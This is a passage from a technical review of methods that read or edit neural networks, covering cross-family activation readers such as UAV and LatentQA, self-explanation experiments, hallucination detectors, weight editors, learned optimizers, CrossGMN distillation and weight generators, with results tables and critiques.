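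Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder stays fixed while the translator learns to make it reproduce the text the target processed. The corpus contains about 469,000 texts of up to 64 tokens, including Wikipedia entries, news and tweets. In the second, the translator and a LoRA adapter on the decoder learn to answer 951,000 questions about such texts, for example "What was this person's profession?"

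In a variant that requires less training, the researchers complete both stages for one target and then freeze the decoder and its LoRA adapter. For the next target, they train only a new translator. This tests whether the decoder's ability to answer questions about activations carries over to another target when a new translator is added.

The team compared UAV with activation oracles and LatentQA readers, each reading its own base model. The test had 1,500 questions about facts, the gist of a text, or properties such as its tone. The team scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order, and BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. Both have a maximum of 1, and BERTScore can be negative for poor answers.

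| Target | Reader | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BERTScore, facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder | 0.254 | 0.344 | 0.374 |
| | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder frozen after training on Llama | 0.260 | 0.347 | 0.372 |
| | Activation oracle | 0.198 | 0.234 | 0.158 |
| | LatentQA | 0.235 | 0.327 | 0.349 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UAV, Llama-3.1-8B decoder | 0.286 | 0.379 | 0.421 |
| | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder | 0.274 | 0.369 | 0.402 |
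| | UAV, Qwen3-4B decoder frozen after training on Qwen | 0.257 | 0.346 | 0.381 |
| | Activation oracle | 0.273 | 0.362 | 0.397 |
| | LatentQA | 0.285 | 0.370 | 0.408 |

A Qwen decoder half the size of Llama read Llama's activations about as well as the two older methods did when they used Llama itself as the reader. Freezing the decoder slightly reduced performance on Llama but not on Qwen. UAV's large lead over the activation oracle on Qwen may partly reflect a poor training run for the oracle, since the two methods performed similarly on Llama. Patchscopes and SelfIE had a ROUGE-L of only 0.06 to 0.07.

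The same Qwen3-4B decoder, with a new translator and LoRA adapter for each target, also worked on two Gemma models and on Yi-1.5-34B. Its highest BERTScore, 0.377, was on Yi, which has more than eight times as many parameters as the decoder, so a large target is not necessarily harder for a small model to read.

Using a small decoder also saves computation. When Gemma-3-12B served as its own decoder, the first stage of training took 7.1 GPU-hours for each pass through the data and the second took 26.5. A decoder with 4 billion parameters reduced these to 2.7 and 11.6 GPU-hours, but the validation loss rose from 1.600 to 1.659. The researchers record the target's activations in advance, so they don't need to keep the larger model in memory during training.

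UAV is "universal" in the sense that its decoder is reused across targets. Even the variant that needs less training requires a translator for each new target, trained on that target's activations. UAV can therefore adapt to a new model family with little training, but it can't read one without any. Training the translator doesn't require knowing the target's secrets, because the correct answers come from the texts.

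For the same reason, the test measures how much of the text UAV can recover, so UAV can pass it by text inversion alone. Its scores on facts and gist fell sharply when the team removed the translator's output, which shows that it needs the activations. But the recovered text often has the wrong details. Two language models compared samples of 50 answers per task with the source texts and judged that 64% to 70% of the answers about facts had roughly the right topic, but only 24% to 30% had roughly the right details. None of the tests used a target with planted knowledge, so it is unknown whether UAV could recover a secret word across families.

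Although UAV's decoder can be reused across target models, it generalized poorly to a new kind of question. A version trained on questions about gist and properties had a BERTScore of 0.143 on factual questions, compared with 0.361 when training included them. Training on factual questions afterwards raised the score to 0.366, but the score on the original questions fell from 0.314 to 0.195.

### Self-reading compared with cross-reading

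When Llama-3.1-8B read its own activations, its ROUGE-L was 0.012 higher than Qwen3-4B's on the same activations (95% interval 0.002 to 0.022). This comparison favours Llama because it is the larger model. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B are closer in size, and on Gemma's activations, Gemma scored 0.004 higher than Qwen on ROUGE-L and 0.004 lower on BERTScore. Both intervals include zero.

A decoder's size can matter more than whether it belongs to the same family as the model it reads. On Llama's activations, Qwen3-14B had a BERTScore of 0.388, slightly above the 0.379 Llama had when reading its own, while Qwen3-0.6B had 0.323. A well-trained translator thus removes most of the disadvantage of using a decoder from another family to recover the content of short texts. Translation degrades precise facts more than general topics, presumably because small errors can confuse similar names or places.

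### Earlier attempts

Before UAV, *Meta-Models* (Costarelli, Allen and Field, October 2024) crossed model families by training the small model Phi-2 to answer yes-or-no questions about the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The training questions covered sentiment, emotion and language, and the test question was whether Llama was lying. Accuracy was about 75% after training on sentiment alone, but fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, when emotion and language were added. Training on all four datasets combined gave about 65%.

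Phi-2 had already trained on Llama's activations, so only the question was new at test time, although Costarelli and colleagues present this as generalization across families. They also put the correct answer to each question in Llama's prompt, so a reader that recovered the text could in principle have detected the lie. Each result averages only two runs, and results varied so much between training mixtures that it is hard to predict how such a reader would do on another question.

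Li and colleagues ran a stricter comparison in 2025. They trained a LatentQA reader based on Ministral-8B to read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, then asked it the same six kinds of factual question they had used to test self-reading. It averaged 8% accuracy, compared with 64% when Llama read its own activations. Patchscopes with a learned linear translation also averaged 8%, but this configuration reached only 12% even when Llama read itself.

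The contrast with UAV probably has two causes. UAV first trains its translator on hundreds of thousands of texts, whereas the Ministral reader had to learn Llama's coordinates from the LatentQA questions alone. UAV was also trained on the kinds of question it was tested on, while the Ministral reader was not. The 8% result therefore shows that question training doesn't automatically produce cross-reading, but it doesn't show that cross-reading is impossible.

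### Do models explain themselves better?

A different team, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), tested the privileged access hypothesis in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. The hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them.

The target in the main experiment was Llama-3.1-8B. The training data were directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in that model's activations, each paired with a description of the text that activates it, such as "city names". The team trained an explainer model to produce the description when they inserted the direction in place of a word. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, they added a learned linear translation for each layer.

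They tested the explainers on 1,550 held-out directions and on two kinds of vector absent from training: whole activations, and differences between the activations for two similar sentences. For held-out directions, the table shows a language model's rating of how closely each description matches the known one. The other vectors have no known description, so their score is the correlation between where the vector is active in a text and where its description predicts it will be. All scores are multiplied by 100.

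| Explainer | Held-out directions | Whole activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial translation | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training direction | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

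Qwen3-8B scored only six points below the target on new directions of a familiar kind. On whole activations, it scored less than half as much as the target and did worse than looking up the most similar training example. Changing the model family therefore hurt performance much more when the kind of input was also new.

Much of the target's advantage on this task seems to come from matching coordinates. Llama-3-8B explained the target as well as the target explained itself, presumably because the two checkpoints share ancestry. Pretraining the translation layer on pairs of activations from the same web texts raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, but despite its larger size, it still scored well below the target.

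The target model, Llama-3.1-8B, also needed fewer training examples than Qwen3-8B. With 0.8% of the training directions, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower. This matters when correct descriptions are hard to produce.

Two other tasks used Qwen3-8B as the target. In the first, the explainer had to predict how the target's answer to "Paris is the capital of" would change if researchers replaced an activation with one from "Rome is the capital of". The trained Qwen3-8B explainer was exactly right in 64.0% of cases and the Llama-3.1-8B explainer in 54.1%. In the second, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict whether removing it would change the target's answer. The Qwen3-8B explainer was right in 83.4% of cases and the Llama-3.1-8B explainer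 in 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B was right in 5.0% of cases on the first task and 8.9% on the second.

In the hint task, the explainer receives only text, so mismatched coordinates can't explain the 25-point gap. Qwen3-8B probably has an advantage because its explainer starts from the same weights that produce the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a related finding that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour better than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. But Barez and colleagues cite a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predict other models'.

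Shared weights also have a drawback, because the reader may answer from its own knowledge, as seen in the experiments with invented people. A reader from another family might translate less accurately, but if it lacked the relevant knowledge, a correct answer would be better evidence about the target.

### Similar vectors are not always usable

A model may be unable to use translated activations even when they closely match its own numerically. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, June 2026) translated activations from Pythia-160M and inserted them into Pythia-410M to see whether they would help it answer questions that require several steps. The linear translation scored well on the usual measure, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the larger model's own activations.

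Without inserted activations, Pythia-410M answered correctly in 8.8% of cases. Adding a weak version of the translated vectors gave 9.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Replacing the model's own activations with the translated ones reduced accuracy to 0.3%. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised accuracy only to 0.8%.

This experiment tests communication between models rather than reading. Pythia-410M had to continue its own computation with the vectors, without any training to interpret them. UAV's decoder only has to answer questions about the vectors it receives, and the translator is trained for that purpose. The two Pythia models also belong to the same family. The result is still a reason not to judge a translation layer by similarity alone.

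### Reading an unseen family without new training

In all the successful cross-family experiments above, some part of the reader had trained on the target's activations. Hallucination detectors, which estimate whether a model's answer is false, come closer to working on an unseen family, but they answer only that one fixed question.

Some results that look like cross-family reading don't involve the other model's activations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained on one model detect other models' false statements almost as well as that model's own. These probes use the activations their own model produces when it processes the other model's text. This is useful for checking text, but it can't reveal information that the other model encodes but leaves out of its text.

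CHORD uses the unseen model's activations. Deng and colleagues trained it on two of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested it on the third without further training. It relies mainly on relations between vectors instead of translating the vectors themselves. These relations change less than the vectors do when the coordinates change. In the two-number example, the vectors for positive sentiment and French are √2 apart in both models, even though each vector's direction differs between the models.

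CHORD pads the vectors to a common length, cuts each into blocks, and treats every block as a node in a graph. The edges record how similar two blocks are and how far apart they are in the text and in the model's layers. At each training step, CHORD treats one of the training models as unseen and favours changes that also improve performance on it.

On unseen Llama and Qwen models, CHORD's average AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for the best method without training and close to 0.5 for ordinary activation probes. This is good evidence that some information about false answers has a similar form in different families, though the similarity may not extend to other questions. A common format for activations is not enough for detectors to generalize. *ActMap* (2026) also converts activations into a fixed-size map that suits any model, but its detectors' decision boundaries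 still differ across tasks, models and sizes.

No published test shows a reader answering open-ended questions about a model family absent from its training without some new training for that family. An auditor who wants to ask about a new family in ordinary words currently has to train at least a translator for it.

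## Readers that edit or generate networks

Some readers output new weights, or a change to a target's activations, instead of a number or a sentence. Researchers can measure success more easily for these readers because they can run the result. They often don't need labelled targets either. For example, they can train a reader to thicken a handwritten digit stored in a network's weights by comparing the edited network's image with one thickened by ordinary software.

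The drawback is that small errors matter more. A reader that predicts an accuracy of 71% instead of 70% is still useful, but weights that are nearly right can give a network that doesn't work. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* describes one cause. If the weights in one layer are typically about 0.5 and those in another about 0.01, an error of 0.01 per weight changes the first layer by about 2% and the second by about 100%, but both errors add the same amount to the squared error. A generator trained on plain squared error therefore tends to reproduce the second layer poorly, and the resulting network may do no better than guessing. The remedy is to rescale the weights before measuring the error.

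### Editing networks that store images

In *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023), Zhou, Yang and colleagues trained readers to edit small networks that each store one image, like those in Ma and colleagues' width experiments. The readers are equivariant, so reordering the target network's neurons reorders the edits in the same way. One reader learned to thicken handwritten digits and another to raise the contrast of colour photographs. The table shows the mean squared error between the edited network's image and the correct one.

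| Reader | Thicker digits | Higher contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.306 | 0.031 |
| Ordinary network, also trained on reordered copies | 0.307 | 0.029 |
| Reader that processes every weight separately | 0.197 | 0.029 |
| Equivariant reader | 0.068 | 0.020 |

Thickening a digit changes its shape, so the reader must account for how the weights work together. The equivariant reader had less than a quarter of the ordinary network's error on this task, and training on reordered copies did not close the gap. The test networks were new but came from the same collection as the training networks. Each reader learned only one edit, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reader can make a kind of edit it wasn't trained on.

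The result was different on a second task, in which the readers chose which 5% of an untrained network's weights to keep so that the network would still train well. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the equivariant reader's choices led to 41.4% accuracy, compared with 21.1% for random choices. But the reader that processes every weight separately reached 42.6%, so this task hardly depends on relations between weights.

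### Learned optimizers

An optimizer edits a network at every step of training. Zhou, Finn and Harrison (2024), in *Universal Neural Functionals*, trained readers to improve on a standard optimizer, using the update

W ← W − α · (m + β · f(W, g, past gradients, t)),

where g is the current gradient, m a running sum of gradients, t the step number and f the reader. With β = 0, this is ordinary gradient descent with momentum. The researchers trained a separate f for each of four tasks: two kinds of image classifier, a recurrent language model and a small transformer language model. The learned optimizers lowered the training loss faster than tuned momentum did, and the new equivariant design was usually the best of them.

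Zhou, Finn and Harrison tested each optimizer on the task and architecture it had trained on, with new random starting weights, and left transfer to other tasks and architectures to future work. They also found that assuming an incorrect symmetry can help. Their design wrongly treats positions within a convolutional network's image filters as interchangeable, but it did better on these networks than the 2023 design, which does not. They suggest that their design was easier to train because it has fewer parameters.

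### Converting one architecture into another

These editors return a network of the same shape as the one they receive, but *CrossGMN* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) trains a reader to produce a smaller network from a larger one. The usual way to do this is distillation, which trains a small network, the student, to match the large network's outputs. CrossGMN gives the student better starting weights, so distillation takes fewer steps.

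The reader receives both the teacher and an initial version of the student. With only the teacher as input, a continuous reader couldn't always produce the best student, because a tiny change in the teacher can make the best student jump. For example, suppose the teacher has the form of the function 2 relu(x) + 5 relu(−x) from the theory section, and the student has one hidden neuron and no biases. The student can represent only one of the two terms, and the best choice is the one with the larger coefficient. If the coefficients change from 4.99 and 5.01 to 5.01 and 4.99, the best choice switches from the second term to the first. A fixed number of distillation steps from a given starting student avoids this problem, because under mild conditions the result varies continuously with both networks.

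CrossGMN represents both networks as graphs and joins them. Where it links a teacher layer to a student layer, it connects every neuron in one to every neuron in the other, because any sparser pattern would depend on neuron order. After several rounds of message passing, it outputs

new student = initial student + s · change,

where s is a fixed scaling constant. Reordering the teacher's neurons has no effect on the result, and reordering the student's neurons reorders the result in the same way. Dayan and colleagues prove that CrossGMN can approximate any continuous conversion with these symmetries if no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases.

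#### How Dayan and colleagues measure speed-up

The initial student is the teacher with some neurons or layers removed by an existing pruning method. For each compression, Dayan and colleagues choose the pruning method that gives the lowest initial loss. They then distil the pruned student until its score stops improving, and count how many steps CrossGMN's student needs to reach the same score. If the pruned student takes 1,000 steps and CrossGMN's takes 250, the speed-up is 4. If CrossGMN's student doesn't reach the score within a fixed budget, they record a failure and a speed-up of 0.

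The main tests used networks that each store one handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Dayan and colleagues then applied the same readers, without retraining, to networks that store pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. The speed-ups in the table are medians.

| Student's hidden layers | Digits: speed-up | Digits: failed | Clothing: speed-up | Clothing: faster than pruning | Clothing: failed |
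|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 8 neurons | 5.20 | 18% | 2.18 | 61% | 33% |
| One layer of 32 neurons | 4.07 | 7% | 3.09 | 86% | 6% |
| One layer of 16 neurons | 8.89 | 13% | 3.78 | 76% | 17% |

The readers still helped in most cases when the stored images changed, though two of the three speed-ups fell by more than half. The median doesn't show the failures, which affected a third of the clothing networks in the first row. Running CrossGMN takes about as long as ten distillation steps, so the speed-ups are nearly as large when measured in computing time. These speed-ups exclude the time spent training CrossGMN and its teachers.

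Part of the speed-up doesn't come from reading the teacher. When Dayan and colleagues removed the connections between the two graphs, so that the reader received only the pruned student, the speed-up in the first row was still 3.18 on digits. Replacing the connections with a summary of the whole teacher gave 3.22. Neuron-level access to the teacher therefore noticeably increases the speed-up, but CrossGMN also learns a general correction for pruned networks. This correction could carry over to clothing without any information about the stored picture, and the same ablation on the clothing networks would show how much of the transfer it explains.

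#### Classifiers and unseen architectures

The gains were much smaller for image classifiers. Median speed-ups for fully connected classifiers were between 1.04 and 1.25. For vision transformers, the speed-up was 1.21 when the number of layers was halved. It was only 0.74 when the attention dimension was halved, which means CrossGMN's weights were a worse starting point than the pruned ones in that case.

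Dayan and colleagues also trained one CrossGMN on four teacher architectures, all converted to a student with one hidden layer of 8 neurons, and tested it on two new architectures.

| Teacher's hidden layers | In training | Speed-up | Faster than pruning | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 | Yes | 1.28 | 60% | 12% |
| Two of 16 | Yes | 1.07 | 55% | 14% |
| One of 32 | Yes | 1.40 | 65% | 6% |
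| Two of 32 | Yes | 1.54 | 66% | 10% |
| All four familiar architectures | Yes | 1.28 | 62% | 10% |
| One of 64 | No | 1.38 | 61% | 11% |
| Four of 16 | No | 0.87 | 41% | 17% |
| Both unseen architectures | No | 1.06 | 51% | 14% |

Across the two unseen architectures, CrossGMN helped about half the time, and its median effect was close to zero. It worked as well with the wider teacher as with familiar ones, but with the deeper teacher it usually did worse than pruning alone. This matches the existing theory, which covers changes in width but not depth. With only one new architecture of each kind, the pattern could be a coincidence. The experiments were also limited to networks of up to about 200,000 parameters.

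### Generating weights from public models

*Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, from October 2025, describes a generator trained on 2,000 public vision models with 171 billion weights in total. Like the reader that Schürholt and colleagues trained without labels, it compresses weights into short vectors and rebuilds the weights from those vectors. To generate a new network, the researchers compress one or more trained networks, called anchors, sample new vectors close to the anchors' vectors, and decode the samples into weights.

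They generated networks in 25 architectures for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 image classes. Before any further training, the networks' accuracy was at or barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The table shows their average accuracy after a little training.

| Starting weights | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.4% | 40.4% |
| Generator trained on one collection of small ResNets | 17.4% | 30.7% |
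| Generator trained on public models | 45.6% | 60.5% |

One large convolutional network reached 72.4% after one epoch (one pass through the training images) when it started from generated weights, compared with 21.1% from random weights. Most of that advantage probably came from the anchor, since each generated network had a trained anchor from a public library. A fairer baseline would add noise to the anchor's weights and train the result for the same time. The comparison between the two generators is more informative and suggests that varied training data help with unfamiliar architectures.

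In the most ambitious test, the generator initialised a language model with GPT-2's architecture and about 125 million parameters. Early in training on web text, the model's loss fell faster than with standard random weights. The generator had been trained only on models from vision categories, though the researchers acknowledge that some of these may have been trained jointly with language.

Faster early training shows that the generated weights are a better starting point than the standard random ones. It doesn't show that they contain anything about language, because weights can also help by having a suitable size in each layer. Shuffling the generated weights within each layer would help separate these explanations, since it keeps their sizes but removes their arrangement. If the anchor was a trained GPT-2, the generated weights may also retain some of its knowledge. A short run can't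 show whether the final model would be better, since a model that starts from random weights may catch up.

In the same project, broader training improved generation in most cases but made reading worse, at least for a simple linear predictor. The large generator trained on public models produced better small classifiers than the specialised generators on four of five image sets, without any training of the generated weights. But its compressed vectors were less useful for predicting a classifier's accuracy. R-squared on three image sets was 0.69, 0.92 and 0.90, compared with 0.93, 0.96 and 0.96 for a model trained only on CIFAR-100 classifiers.

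Another experiment varied the generator's training data and measured the accuracy of the ResNet-18 classifiers it generated on CIFAR-10. Training on 360 ResNets gave 10.7% accuracy, close to chance, while training on 2,000 vision transformers gave 31.4%. The transformer set contained about 17 times as much data, so quantity apparently mattered more than a matching architecture. Training on 2,000 models of all kinds gave 40.7%, but on CIFAR-100 this mixture did worse than transformers alone (26.2% against 32.2%).

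### Memorised checkpoints

A generator could do well by reproducing networks from its training data. *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints* (2022) includes an early test of this. Its generator takes a network's current weights and a desired performance, and outputs improved weights. The researchers counted an output as showing some degree of generalization if it was closer to one of 200 saved versions of the held-out network it started from than to any of the millions of versions in the training data. But the test is easy to pass, because a generator that hardly changed the starting weights would also stay close to the held-out network.

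Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, examined four representative generators and found that they mostly memorise. Their outputs were copies of training networks or, at best, simple interpolations between them. None beat simple methods, such as adding noise to existing weights or averaging them, at producing networks that are both new and accurate. Neither data augmentation nor changing the factors that usually cause memorisation in image generators solved the problem.

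High accuracy is weak evidence that a generator has learned how weights produce behaviour. In *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) train a generator to follow the path that gradient descent takes from random to trained weights. They report that it matches or beats earlier methods at generating weights of the kind it trained on. A generator that stored its training networks could do the same, so the result needs a comparison with the nearest training network and with simple baselines.

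Zeng and colleagues' findings don't necessarily apply to editors. CrossGMN, for example, has to match a specific teacher it didn't see in training, so a stored student would usually represent the wrong picture.

### Steering a target through a reader

An activation reader can also change a target's behaviour, without any training in editing. LatentQA's developers use the loss on which they trained their reader to answer questions. If h is the target's activation, q a question and y the desired answer, the loss is

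−log p(y | q, h).

Steering keeps the reader fixed and changes the activations h, whereas ordinary training does the reverse. The gradient of the loss with respect to h gives the direction of the change. If the question is how the assistant will speak and the desired answer is "Politely", moving h in this direction makes the reader more likely to report politeness. A user can thus describe the desired change in words instead of collecting examples of the behaviour. The developers used the method to reduce bias on stereotyped sentences, control the sentiment of generated text and bring out harmful capabilities.

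Steering requires more of the reader than answering questions does. The gradient favours any change that makes the desired answer more probable, even one that exploits an error in the reader and leaves the target as rude as before. Evidence that steering worked therefore has to come from the target's own output, not from the reader's answers about it. The risk of exploiting a reader error is probably greatest for behaviours unlike those in the reader's training, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that earlier work had not tested LatentQA readers on tasks very different from their training.

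### Where editing and reading stop transferring

Editors and readers can be compared only roughly, because they have different tasks and scores. Both transfer less well when the images behind the networks change, but neither fails completely. They differ most clearly on new architectures, where Kozyra and Bronstein's reader still ranked transformers well but CrossGMN failed on deeper teachers. Editing itself may explain little of this difference, because the reader was trained on 43 architectures and CrossGMN on only four. A CrossGMN trained on many depths would be a fairer comparison. Ranking networks is also easier than producing weights that work.

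Failures are easier to handle in editing than in auditing. Someone using CrossGMN can test its student against the pruned one and keep whichever is better, so a failure wastes only some computing time. An auditor who receives a wrong report about a hidden behaviour often can't check it this way.

For networks that edit other networks, a new kind of edit is the equivalent of a new kind of question. The image editors and CrossGMN each learned a single operation, so they can't attempt new ones. Steering through LatentQA accepts any instruction in words, so it can attempt new edits, but its success depends on whether the reader generalizes to the question behind the instruction.
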